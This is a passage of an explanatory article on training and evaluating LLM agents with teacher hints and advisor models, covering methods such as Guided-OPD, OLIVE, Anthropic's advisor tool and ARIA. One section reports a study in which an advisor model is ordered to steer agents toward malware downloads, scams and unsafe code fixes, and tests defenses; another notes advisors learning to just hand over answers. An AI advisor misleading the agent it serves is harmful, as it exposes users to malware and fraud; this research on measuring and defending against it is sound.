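In Guided-OPD, the teacher takes whole turns in the agent's place. A random draw before each turn decides which of them acts. The teacher's probability of acting falls from 1 to 0 over the first 80% of training, and the agent acts alone for the rest. The agent learns from its own turns to avoid actions the teacher would be unlikely to take, and from the teacher's turns to cover the full range of actions the teacher might take.

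Li, Zheng and colleagues trained three small Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Average unaided success was 15.0%, 19.9% and 25.4%, compared with 11.3%, 16.1% and 21.1% with scoring alone.

The fading matters a great deal. For the middle-sized model, these were the results when the teacher's share of turns stayed the same throughout:

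| Teacher's share of turns | Success rate | Average score, with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| None (scoring alone) | 16.1% | 32.3 |
| 25% | 16.1% | 34.4 |
| 50% | 15.6% | 35.2 |
| 75% | 14.8% | 35.9 |
| Fading from 100% to none | 19.9% | 37.9 |

With more teacher turns, the agent got further into its tasks but finished fewer of them. Li and colleagues suggest that it learned to imitate the teacher's intermediate steps and had too little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. A linear fade gave 17.0% and an exponential one 15.8%, so the size of the gain may depend on a lucky choice of schedule.

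Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later also found that Guided-OPD works better than scoring alone. *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* uses Guided-OPD as a baseline for their own method, OLIVE. In OLIVE, the agent always goes first, acting for 5 or 10 turns depending on the environment. The teacher then takes over for up to 5 turns, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The agent trains only on the teacher's turns, with its own turns left in the context as the situation to recover from. As the agent improves, it reaches new situations, and the teacher's turns start from those.

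The success rates below are for Qwen3-1.7B, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. In the game TextCraft, the agent crafts items from recipes, and in SearchQA it answers questions.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 0.1% | 23.0% | 30.5% |
| Scoring alone | 22.3% | 0.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |
| Guided-OPD | 27.1% | 0.8% | 45.5% | 37.5% |
| OLIVE | 40.0% | 7.5% | 55.3% | 39.1% |
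| The teacher itself | 52.1% | 15.6% | 85.5% | 55.1% |

On a fifth environment, OLIVE and Guided-OPD tied. The limit of scoring is clearest in ScienceWorld, where the agent almost never succeeds, so the teacher has almost nothing but failed attempts to score.

OLIVE needs only the teacher's text, so the teacher can be a closed commercial model. With GPT-5.4-mini as the teacher on ScienceWorld, the agent trained with OLIVE at first did worse than one trained on a fixed set of the same teacher's attempts. The fixed set stopped helping after two passes, and by the fifth pass the OLIVE agent was 13% ahead.

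The teachers in Guided-OPD and OLIVE see only what the agent sees, so they have no answer to leak. They must therefore be able to do the task without it. Giving a teacher the answer would make up for a lack of skill, but its turns could then leak the answer, as SPROUT's starting turns can.

### A good start that taught nothing

The agent also has to train on what the teacher contributed. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *PIVOT*, using logic puzzles and no tools. In one of the puzzles, Survo, the solver fills a grid with numbers that add up to the given row and column totals. Qwen3-1.7B almost never solved the hard version. In some of its training attempts, the researchers gave it the opening of a correct solution and rewarded it for finishing correctly, but didn't train it to write the opening. Afterwards it solved 0.14% of new puzzles without help. When they also trained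 it to write the opening, it solved 59%.

The first model had practised finishing puzzles from a position it could not reach by itself. A visible hint could cause the same problem. If the hint contains the difficult idea and the loss covers only what the agent wrote afterwards, the agent may never practise coming up with the idea.

PIVOT therefore combines the two approaches. In two of every eight attempts, the student writes the first 512 tokens, a stronger teacher model writes up to 4,096 more, and the student finishes. The verifier rewards the whole attempt, and a second loss trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities on the tokens the teacher wrote. The student's average success rate across three puzzles was 35.6%, compared with 19.5% for a method that scored the student's own text and never intervened.

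The timing results are relevant to agents too. With an earlier version of the loss, help after 512 tokens worked better than help at the start on all three puzzles (19% against 15% on Minesweeper). Replacing the student's opening with the teacher's made the results much worse, so the benefit came from continuing the student's own work. On Minesweeper, help after 2,048 tokens did worse than help at the start, apparently because the student ran out of room to finish. Scores fell on every puzzle when Yang and colleagues split the same amount of teacher text into shorter pieces across more attempts.

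### Visible hints, hidden scoring and teacher turns compared

A closed model usually can't do the scoring, because scoring requires the model's probability for every token the agent wrote. It can still supply the privileged information, as a diagnosis or a list of tool calls, for a copy of the agent to read while scoring.

| | Visible hint | Hidden scoring | Teacher turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the teacher must expose | A short text | Its probabilities for the agent's tokens | Its actions and reasoning as text, plus probabilities in Guided-OPD and PIVOT |
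| Can a closed commercial model serve? | Yes | Only to write what the scoring model reads | Yes in OLIVE, no in Guided-OPD and PIVOT |
| What can leak | The answer, into the agent's context | A preference for steps that only the answer explains, and phrases such as "the hint" | Steps that only the answer explains, if the teacher has the answer |
| What is missing at test time | The hint | The information that justified the scores | The teacher's rescue from a bad position |

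## Advisors for agents doing real work

When an agent does real work, there is no reference answer for an advisor model to leak. A company that asks an agent to find the invoice with the wrong total doesn't know which one it is. If the advisor works out that it is invoice 37, it should tell the agent directly, because the user only wants the invoice found. The advisor can also give useful hints that may give too much away in training, such as "Add up every line of each invoice, including delivery."

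The risks are now cost, dependence and bad advice. Each consultation costs money and takes time. An agent that relies on its advisor may fail when the advisor is unavailable. The advice may also be wrong, and the advisor has no known answer to check it against.

### Anthropic's advisor tool

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a tool that lets a cheaper model consult a stronger one during a task. Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the current documentation, describes a consultation like this:

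1. The agent decides when to consult and calls the advisor as it would call a search engine. The call itself contains no question.
2. Anthropic's servers send the advisor the whole transcript, including the developer's instructions, the tool results and whatever the agent has just written.
3. The advisor, which has no tools, writes its advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens.
4. The agent receives the advice without the advisor's reasoning and carries on.

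In the invoice task, the transcript after turn 3 contains 64 printed totals but only the lines of invoice 52. The advisor could notice the missing delivery charge, but it could not identify invoice 37 without its lines. The most useful advice would be a method for checking all 64. The agent can include a specific question in the text just before the call, which the advisor also reads.

A developer can limit the length of the advice and the number of consultations between one user message and the next. The number is unlimited by default. If a call fails, for example because the advisor is overloaded, the agent continues without advice. The September version of Anthropic's *Advisor tool* required the advisor to be at least as capable as the agent. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users can't set a limit or force a consultation, but Anthropic says they can ask for more or fewer consultations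 in their instructions.

When the newest Opus model is the advisor, its advice is encrypted. The agent can read the advice but the developer can't, so the developer has no way to check it as a builder checks hints in training. Claude Opus 4.8, an older advisor, returns text the developer can read.

### What the advice gained and cost

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), the launch announcement, reports that advice from Opus 4.6 raised Sonnet 4.6's score on a set of software problems by 2.7 percentage points and cut the cost per task by 11.9%. An advisor can lower the total cost if good advice saves the agent enough work. However, some of the saving may come from turning off thinking, since Sonnet used adaptive thinking when it worked alone but not when it had the advisor. Sonnet with the advisor also received extra instructions.

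The comparison for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, is cleaner because thinking was off both with and without the advisor. On BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate facts on the web, Haiku's score rose from 19.7% alone to 41.2% with an Opus advisor. That was still 29% below the score of Sonnet alone. Each task with the advisor cost more than with Haiku alone, but 85% less than with Sonnet.

On short tasks, the advisor can cost more than the agent. In a sample response in the documentation, the agent writes 531 tokens, and the advisor writes 1,612 at a higher price per token. On a hard reasoning test, advisors without a length limit wrote about 4,200 to 5,900 tokens per call. A limit of 2,048 tokens cut the output to about a seventh with no detectable loss of quality, though Anthropic tested only 40 problems per setting.

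According to Anthropic, advice helps less as the agent's own ability approaches the advisor's. Haiku gained much more than Sonnet, which fits this, but the two gains come from different benchmarks. Anthropic also tested reminding agents to consult the advisor before their second turn. This raised Haiku 4.5's success rate by about 7 points, made no measurable difference to Sonnet's and slightly lowered Opus's.

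Consulting too early can also do harm. On tasks where the agent would normally have waited until turn 7 or later, the same reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. An advisor consulted early has little to read, and the early call may replace a better-timed one. Under the suggested instructions for coding, the agent therefore looks around first, consults the advisor before it writes anything, and consults again when it is stuck, changing its approach or about to finish.

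A stricter rule made Haiku consult the advisor before its first change to any file. In Anthropic's internal tests, this rule raised success on coding tasks by about 7.5 points but lowered accuracy on web browsing by about 4. The best rule for consulting therefore depends on the kind of work.

### Rewarding a small advisor for a large model's results

An advisor doesn't have to be stronger than the agent if it has learned something the agent doesn't know. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) trains small open-weight models to advise closed commercial ones. The advisor reads the task and writes advice, the closed model does the task, and the advisor receives a reward based on the result. GRPO then updates only the advisor, so ordinary paid access to the closed model is enough.

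That access can still be expensive. Training on 200 examples for 20 passes, with eight pieces of advice each time, takes 32,000 calls. The researchers therefore trained each advisor with a cheap model and then tested it with a stronger one:

| Task | Cheap model | Alone | With advisor | Stronger model | Alone | With advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 76.8% | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
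| Translation from Kalamang, a language with very few texts, similarity score | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Software fixes, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |

Only the software task involves an agent with tools. There the advisor wrote new advice every five steps, and its reward depended on speed as well as success. Both models needed fewer steps and fixed about as many problems as before. The reduction was 24.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17% for Gemini 3 Pro. (The abstract gives 24.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, which doesn't match the step counts.)

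Untrained advisors could do harm. One cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's steps to 13.7 but lowered its success rate from 61.2% to 52.6%. Another lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on the tax problems from 64.8% to 52.0%. In the translation task, the advisor helped GPT-5 far less than it helped GPT-4o mini, probably because the advisor had learned little that GPT-5 lacked. On the tax problems, the stronger model instead gained more, but that test had only 25 problems.

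### Advice before every response, or none

An advisor consulted at every turn needs a way to stay silent. In *ADVISD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to advise Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before each of the agent's responses, the advisor writes either advice or a marker that means "no advice". The advice doesn't stay in the agent's history after that response.

The advisor learns partly from GRPO, with the agent's final score as the reward, but that score doesn't show which advice was bad. Suppose an agent searches for flights competently but guesses the passenger's identifier when it makes the booking. Advice to look up the identifier would fix the failure, while more detailed advice about searching would change nothing. AdviSD tries to learn mainly from the turns where advice matters:

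1. After an imperfect attempt, another model reviews the record, flags up to five of the advisor's decisions and suggests corrections.
2. The system measures how much the original advice changes the predicted probability of the agent's response, and drops flagged advice that barely changes it.
3. A copy of the advisor that can read the feedback then teaches the advisor that can't, by self-distillation.

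If $y$ is the agent's recorded response, with $T$ tokens, and $C^+$ and $C^-$ are the agent's context with and without the advice, the measure in step 2 is

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(y_t \mid C^+, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid C^-, y_{<t})\Big]$$

This is hint reliance per token, but calculated with the advisor's probabilities because the agent's aren't available when it is a closed model. HiLL penalises high reliance, whereas AdviSD keeps flagged advice only when $c$ is large in either direction, because the agent will still have its advisor. AdviSD also keeps all flagged turns where the advisor gave no advice, since $c$ is zero there by definition.

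Agrawal and colleagues use a simple model to explain why the selection helps. As an advisor improves, failures that good advice could prevent become rare, while unpreventable ones stay as common as before. A growing share of the corrections therefore comes from unpreventable failures, where the choice of advice makes no difference. Suppose training on corrections from preventable failures would lead the advisor to choose the useful advice 80% of the time, while training on the others would lead it to choose at random. An advisor trained only on corrections ends up with log-odds equal to the average log-odds of the corrections it keeps. If half of them come from each kind of failure, the average is $\tfrac12\log 4 \approx 0.69$, and the advisor chooses the useful advice 67% of the time. If only a fifth come from unpreventable failures, it does so 75% of the time.

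These are average scores on BFCL-v3, the benchmark of tool use that SEAL also used:

| Advisor | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 54.9% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| Another copy of the agent's own model | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with GRPO alone | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdviSD | 67.8% | 63.1% |

Choosing the same number of corrections per attempt at random gave scores of 62.9% and 60.6%, so most of the gain over GRPO depends on which corrections the advisor learns from. Without further training, the trained advisors also raised scores on four other benchmarks by an average of 2.7 points for Gemini and 3.6 for Claude. A small trained advisor can beat a frontier model that hasn't been trained to advise, although the small advisor has to run before every response.

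### Letting the agent call for help

The advisors used by Polezhaev and colleagues give advice only when the agent calls them, at most three times per attempt. As with Anthropic's tool, the call contains no question.

In training, the system stops an attempt at a random step and has the advisor, Qwen3-4B, write 16 different pieces of advice. The agent continues once from that step with each piece, which earns a reward if its continuation succeeds. The agent's weights never change. As in SPROUT, the builder must be able to restore the environment.

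These are success rates with Qwen3-4B as the agent, on questions that require several searches and on household tasks:

| Advisor | Search in 20 passages | Search in Wikipedia | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 10.4% | 23.8% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 23.3% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
| Kimi K3, a much stronger model, untrained as an advisor | 29.1% | 19.2% | 30.2% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B | 46.9% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

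A strong model can be a bad advisor. When Kimi K3 answered the passage questions, advice from another copy of Kimi K3 lowered its success rate from 38.6% to 30.2%. Advice from the small trained model raised it to 51.0%.

Part of the reason may be that different agents need different advice. On web research questions, the small agent tended to stop before it had enough evidence and gained most from suggestions about what to search for next. A larger agent, Qwen3.8-27B, tended to keep searching after it had enough and gained most from advice to answer. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the agents chose when to ask for advice.

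In the same study, training the agent itself on the passage questions raised its success rate to 49.7% without an advisor, slightly more than the untrained agent achieved with one. A developer who can train the agent may therefore prefer to, since the agent keeps the skill when the advisor is unavailable. Adding a new advisor, trained with the improved agent, raised the rate further to 63.6%.

These advisors also have an incentive to hand over the answer. Polezhaev and colleagues warn that on tasks a model can solve in one step, such as a mathematics problem, the advisor's best strategy may be to solve the problem and tell the agent to copy the solution. This doesn't harm the user if the solution is right, but the advisor has learned to solve those problems rather than to advise, and its skill may not carry over to other agents or tasks.

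### Learning when advice is worth its price

A small table of learned values can determine when the agent consults the advisor, in place of a third model. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARIA, a controller that makes this choice before the agent's next step, when progress stalls, and just before the agent delivers the final result. The agent is Gemini 3 Flash with little reasoning, and the advisor is Gemini 3.1 Pro with a lot.

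ARIA sorts each moment by how far the task has got (four stages), whether the latest output shows an error, no error or nothing yet, and whether the agent has already had advice. This gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 situations. For each, the controller learns the average return from consulting and from staying silent, and later picks the better option. The return for an attempt is

$$G = Y - \lambda\,\frac{\bar c}{\Delta}\,N$$

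where $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $N$ is the number of consultations, $\bar c$ is the average cost of one, and $\Delta$ is the average cost per attempt of consulting at every opportunity. With $\lambda = 0.10$, if consulting at every opportunity means four calls, each call costs 0.025. The controller should then consult when it expects advice to raise the chance of success by more than 2.5 points. This is the same trade-off as in the interruption rule, but ARIA learns the effect of advice directly from results and needs no separate estimates of repair and damage.

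The researchers allowed at most four consultations per attempt. Each cell gives the success rate and the cost of the test:

| Who decides when to consult | Software fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Customer service (τ²-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: agent alone | 18.0%, $11.48 | 21.3%, $9.76 | 72.5%, $5.07 |
| Chance, at roughly ARIA's rate | 28.0%, $17.33 | 30.7%, $22.25 | 85.8%, $8.24 |
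| The model that coordinates the agent | 29.3%, $15.77 | 30.0%, $18.47 | 87.5%, $6.16 |
| Every opportunity | 34.0%, $21.39 | 35.3%, $27.94 | 87.5%, $9.01 |
| Fixed rules based on Anthropic's advice | 41.3%, $21.50 | 34.7%, $27.47 | 83.3%, $7.13 |
| ARIA | 48.0%, $22.09 | 34.7%, $24.93 | 93.3%, $7.77 |
| Nobody: advisor does the task | 62.0%, $45.90 | 51.3%, $60.99 | 98.3%, $22.50 |

ARIA cost 35% to 48% as much as giving the whole task to the stronger model, and it closed 44% to 81% of the gap in success. On the software tasks, it did 20 points better than consulting at random with a similar number of calls, so the timing of the calls mattered. On the command-line tasks, which vary more, it only matched the fixed rules, at a slightly lower cost.

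The best time to ask for advice depended on the task. More than half of ARIA's consultations on software tasks came just before delivery, while 82% of those on customer service tasks came in the later steps before the delivery stage. The coordinating model asked for advice only about once every two attempts, and usually late. This suggests models may be poor judges of when they need help, although a different prompt might have made this one ask more often.

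Using the stronger model throughout would solve seven more tasks than ARIA for an extra $23.81, or about $3.40 each, if the costs are for one run through the 50 software tasks, as they appear to be. A company that values a fixed bug at more than that would do better with the stronger model. Extra spending could also pay for repeated attempts instead of advice.

Sowietzki and colleagues had a language model classify the remaining failures. On the software tasks, the most common problem was that the agent ignored advice, which accounted for 58% of ARIA's failures. People who checked a sample confirmed that the agent had received relevant advice and not acted on it. Better timing can't fix this, and an agent that is more willing to follow its advisor will also follow more bad advice.

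### Honest and malicious advisors

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how easily bad advice misleads an agent. The first version appeared in February 2026, and the figures here are from the October revision. Six models acted as the agent, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The advisor, GPT-5, knew the best action and had orders either to recommend it or to steer the agent away from it. There were three kinds of task:

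- finding a safe game download among websites with viruses (4 tasks)
- choosing the best offer in an online marketplace while avoiding a scam (10 tasks)
- choosing which of four proposed code changes safely fixes a vulnerability (10 tasks)

Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. Honest advice raised this by 19.9 points, to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6 points, to about 31%. These rates are only an indirect measure of how often the agents followed the advice, because an agent can reject bad advice and still choose wrongly. Skill at the task offered little protection against malicious advice. Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the website tasks but only 10 on the code tasks.

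The agents could often tell good advice from bad when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated actions recommended by honest advisors at 0.54 on average and those recommended by malicious advisors at −0.47. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents trusted the advisor without judging the advice themselves. The researchers tested two remedies.

One defense is a warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative and that the agent should follow it only if it seems correct. The other, a "vigilance harness", splits the decision into three separate queries. One extracts the advisor's recommended action, another rates that action without access to the advisor's arguments, and a third chooses an action without any advice. A formula then updates the system's trust in the advisor, and the system follows the advice only if that trust exceeds its estimate of the agent's own ability.

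| Protection | Success with malicious advice | Success with honest advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Harness | 67% | 74% |

With the harness, success stays close to the agent's unaided 71% whichever advisor it has. The harness mostly protects the agent by making it ignore advice. The formula explains why. If trust starts at 0.5 and the recommended action gets a positive rating $v$, trust after one piece of advice is

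$$0.5 + 0.25\,v^2$$

An agent with an estimated ability of 0.7 will therefore follow the advice instead of its own choice only if $v$ is above 0.89. In a task with a single decision, even good advice will rarely be rated that high.

By these averages, the harness raises the overall success rate only if at least about a third of the advice is malicious. A developer who chooses the advisor should see much less malicious advice than that. But this calculation counts all failures equally, and installing a virus is much worse than failing to find a download. For actions with serious consequences, the harness could be worthwhile even if malicious advice is rare.

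An agent with suitable tools can also test the advice. If an advisor names invoice 37, the agent can open it, add up the lines and compare the result with the printed total. Anthropic's suggested instructions tell the agent to give advice serious weight, but to adapt when a recommended step fails or a source contradicts a specific claim. They also tell it to consult the advisor again if its own evidence conflicts with the advice. The coding agents in *Under the Influence* could not run the code they were choosing between, so bad advice might mislead an agent less often when it can run tests.

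## Measuring whether the hints helped

"The hints raised the success rate" can refer to any of three quantities:

- **Success with hints:** how often the agent finishes a task while the teacher helps.
- **Unaided success on the same tasks:** how often it finishes its training tasks after training, with no teacher present.
- **Unaided success on new tasks:** how often it finishes tasks it has never seen, with no teacher present.

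Success with hints is the right measure for a product that keeps its advisor, but when the hints are only for training, unaided success on new tasks matters most.

Suppose an agent trains on 50 sets of invoices, each with one wrong total, and gets a hint whenever its first answer is wrong. These figures are invented:

| | Before training | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with hints | 45% | 70% | 95% |
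| Unaided success, same tasks | 20% | 45% | 60% |
| Unaided success, new tasks | 20% | 26% | 14% |

In the first half of training, the agent learns to add up every line, which helps on every set. In the second half, it memorises the faulty invoice in many of the 50 sets, and in the others it learns to guess at once and wait for the hint. On a new set, it has no memorised answer and gets no hint, so it does worse than before training. A builder who watched only the first row would keep training, even though the agent was at its best midway through.

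In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, school students who used plain GPT-4 did 48% better during practice.

Students who had practiced with a version of the tool without safeguards did 17% worse, once they lost access, than students who had never had it. A version with safeguards raised practice results by 127% and largely avoided this later drop, so practice results alone could not show which students were learning.

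Researchers can also misread their own comparisons. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026), models trained on mathematics with gradually withdrawn hints averaged 62.6 on tests without hints, compared with 60.8 for models that had hints throughout training. The researchers take this as evidence against dependence on hints, but the lower score is what we would expect if the models that kept their hints had come to depend on them. Testing both kinds of model with and without hints would help settle the question.

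### MINT, an early benchmark with tools and feedback

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark MINT from 586 tasks selected from eight older test sets: 316 reasoning questions, 136 programming problems and 134 household tasks from ALFWorld. The agent has five turns to run Python code or propose an answer, and it may propose at most two answers. In the baseline, a simulated user replies "Your answer is wrong" if the first answer fails. In the other condition, GPT-4 plays a more helpful user and comments on every turn.

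GPT-4's comments raised the success rates of all 20 models tested, by 1.7 to 17.2 percentage points. GPT-3.5, for example, went from 36.2% to 51.4%. When GPT-4 was the agent, its own comments lowered its score by 0.7 points. The scores are out of date because the models are from 2023 or earlier, but the experiments still show what a benchmark of this kind needs to control.

Wang and colleagues also kept GPT-3.5 as the agent and changed the model that wrote the comments. CodeLlama-34B-Instruct scored 19.1 points lower than GPT-3.5 on the tasks, yet its comments raised GPT-3.5's score by 3.2 points. That gain is about 19 tasks and could be luck. Their results give firmer evidence that a better solver can be a bad teacher. A version of GPT-3.5 with a longer context scored 4.1 points higher than the agent, but its comments lowered the agent's score by 10.4 points.

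The appendix gives the prompt GPT-4 received for writing the comments. It contained the agent's trajectory, the tool descriptions, an example of good feedback, and a field for the correct solution, which was normally filled with "NOT GIVEN". GPT-4's instructions were to guide the agent like a teacher, without disclosing the solution or details of the answer.

A teacher can still give away an answer that it works out itself. In a sample trajectory, the agent has to find the product of the three roots of $x^3 - 3x - 5 = 0$. It calculates −5, and GPT-4 approves the result and tells it to submit. After the simulated user rejects the answer, GPT-4 writes out the correct formula with the numbers filled in, $(-1)^3 \times (-5)/1$, which the agent only has to evaluate to get 5. Wang and colleagues report no check for leaks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from comments like this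 one.

They did test what happened when GPT-4 saw the correct solution, and when the agent learned only whether each turn was good or bad. The table gives the change in GPT-3.5's success rate, in percentage points:

| Feedback | Reasoning | Household tasks | Programming | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's usual comments | +13.4 | +24.6 | +9.6 | +15.1 |
| Comments from GPT-4 with the solution | +16.9 | −9.0 | +18.4 | +11.4 |
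| Only "good" or "bad" | +2.2 | +6.0 | +0.7 | +2.7 |

Seeing the solution helped GPT-4 teach reasoning and programming, though leaked answers may explain part of the improvement. It made GPT-4's teaching worse on the household tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 became confused when the agent's actions differed from the reference actions, even if the agent could still have succeeded.

### How much comes from trying again

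An agent that gets feedback usually also gets another attempt, so any improvement may come from the extra attempt rather than the feedback. Cupiał and colleagues separated the two effects in a study where the models used no tools. Thirteen open-weight models each served as both student and teacher. In the main experiment, the teachers had no reference answers.

In one control, a student whose answer was wrong received only a fixed request to revise its solution. In another, the student's own model wrote the feedback. The table shows how many percentage points the students gained between their first attempt and their tenth:

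| Problems | Fixed request | Own model's feedback | Best teacher | Fixed request as a share of best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +20.7 | +24.7 | +36.9 | 56% |
| Programming | +17.8 | +23.8 | +35.1 | 51% |
| Language puzzles | +7.6 | +9.1 | +17.6 | 43% |
| Grid puzzles | +11.6 | +17.1 | +23.1 | 50% |

About half of the gain appeared in the control, which had no teacher, so without the control a reader might overestimate the teacher's effect. The teacher's true contribution may be even smaller, because the researchers picked each student's best teacher out of 13 using the same scores they report, and some of those scores will have been high by chance.

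The row for grid puzzles is less reliable than the others. Gemma4-31B got about 53% right on its first attempt in the runs with feedback, but 10.5% in the run with the fixed request. The first attempt comes before any message, so the two figures should be nearly equal.

The fixed request also isn't quite the same as working alone. The student receives it only after a wrong answer, and the episode ends at the first correct one, so the student learns from the verifier whether each answer was right. An agent doing real work would have to decide for itself when to stop.

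Gains varied widely between students, which the averages don't show. In mathematics, GPT-OSS-120B gained 14.3 points from the fixed request and 15.0 with its best teacher, a difference of only 0.7 points. Llama-3.1-8B gained 15.2 points from the request and 40.8 with its best teacher. More detailed feedback can even do harm. On the planning puzzles in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-mini did steadily worse under one style of prompt as the feedback became more informative.

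Cupiał and colleagues also had a judge model check for leaks in mathematics and the language puzzles, and it flagged at most 5% of the teachers' messages. But a student can receive nine messages on one problem, and if each has an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 37%. They did not audit the grid puzzles. In the grid example they publish, the teacher states the correct rotation for all four parts of the grid, so the student only has to carry out the rotations.

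### Good solvers, good teachers and good students

In roughly 30% to 40% of comparisons between two teachers of the same student, the teacher that was worse at solving the problems produced the better result. A teacher also has to find the student's mistake and explain it in a way the student can use, and solving the problem doesn't require either skill.

Gemma4-26B, for example, was the best teacher for ten of the 13 students, including GPT-OSS-120B. It did so even though it solved only about 24% of the mathematics problems at its first attempt, compared with about 55% for GPT-OSS-120B. That first score may understate its ability, because it reached 67% after ten attempts with its own feedback, and Cupiał and colleagues warn that a very large jump at the second attempt can come from problems with formatting. A builder should therefore choose a teacher by testing it with the student it will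 teach.

Across student-teacher pairs, the choice of student explained roughly 80% to 96% of the variation in gains, while the choice of teacher explained roughly 1% to 13%. Cupiał and colleagues conclude that the ability to act on feedback is a central bottleneck.

Part of that variation comes from how much each student benefits from extra attempts, not from feedback. With only the fixed request, the students' gains in mathematics ranged from 7.4 to 49.6 points. The choice of teacher still matters to a builder who can't change the student, since the best and worst teachers for the same student differed by 9 to 16 points on average.

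*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that the student can limit how much feedback helps. The feedback model saw the correct answer, and a full solution where one was available, but a filter masked the final answer in its messages. Students had up to ten attempts at each question in mathematics, science and general knowledge, without tools. They stopped improving before they reached the score estimated for a student that used all the feedback correctly. When the strongest student, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, kept failing, it was usually because it had not followed clear and accurate feedback. Newer models may follow feedback better.

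### Hints with the wrong content

A fixed request controls for the extra attempt, but a real hint is also longer and more specific. A hint written for something else controls for that. Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues used one in their study of multiple-choice questions about pictures, which involved no tools:

| Condition | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 78.3% | 82.9% | 84.4% |
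| No hint, second run | 77.2% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| Fixed instruction to look at the evidence | 76.2% | 85.5% | 84.6% |
| Hint written for a different picture | 74.9% | 81.4% | 84.0% |
| Real hint | 84.3% | 90.6% | 88.1% |

The second run shows how much scores vary by chance. Only the real hint clearly helped all three models, so its benefit depended on its information about that picture. The wrong hint lowered Haiku's score by 3.4 points, so using it as the only comparison would make the real hint's benefit to Haiku look like 9.4 points instead of 6.0.

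In other tasks, the content of the feedback has made little measurable difference. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had models write tests for programs over three rounds, and after each round told them which known bugs each test input had caught. In a placebo version, the amount of feedback stayed the same but the researchers shuffled which input had caught which bug. Real feedback scored 0.13 points higher than the placebo for one model and 0.50 points lower for the other.

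In a follow-up on other problems, real feedback scored 1.99 points higher with one model and 0.28 points higher with the other. Liang and colleagues had decided beforehand to count a benefit only if it was clearly above 2 points, and to call the two versions equivalent only if the whole margin of error lay within 2 points of zero. Neither model's result met either condition, so the question remains open.

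The content of the feedback mattered much more in *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026), where models translated written requirements into formal logic. Replacing informative corrections with a bare request to retry removed most of the gain. A written requirement often leaves out something only its author knows, such as a threshold, and a model can't recover that by trying again.

A wrong hint used as a control must differ enough from the real hint. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies small agents that become more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. Showing them the failure of a different call had most of the same effect. But the two calls shared most of their text, so the control contained much of what it was meant to leave out. The researchers recommend using an unrelated call.

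### A minimal experiment with five conditions

A builder can combine these controls in one experiment. Suppose the builder has 400 office tasks, saves each attempt after turn 3, and continues it from there under five conditions. The table shows what the invoice agent would receive, with invented success rates for all 400 tasks:

| Condition | What the agent receives | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | Extra turns that cost as much computing time as the teacher would | 40% |
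| Fixed message | "Check your work and try again." | 44% |
| Borrowed hint | "The return flight has to leave after the meeting ends." | 43% |
| Real hint | "An invoice total includes every line, not just the goods." | 62% |
| Answer | "The answer is invoice 37." | 96% |

Each comparison isolates something different:

| Comparison | What it isolates | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed message and no teacher | The effect of a prompt to look again, compared with more time to work | +4 |
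| Borrowed hint and fixed message | The effect of specific-sounding advice, whatever it says | −1 |
| Real hint and borrowed hint | The effect of advice that fits the task | +19 |
| Answer and real hint | How much room for improvement the hint leaves | +34 |
| Real hint and no teacher | Whether the teacher is worth its cost | +22 |

The agent must have the same number of submissions in every condition. If the agent without a teacher uses its extra computing time to make several full attempts, it must choose one answer to submit without using the verifier. Otherwise it gets information that the other agents lack.

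The 19-point effect of fitting hints to the task includes any effect of leaked answers. A hint such as "Look at invoice 37" fits the task but can also give away part of the answer, so the builder still needs the separate checks for leaks.

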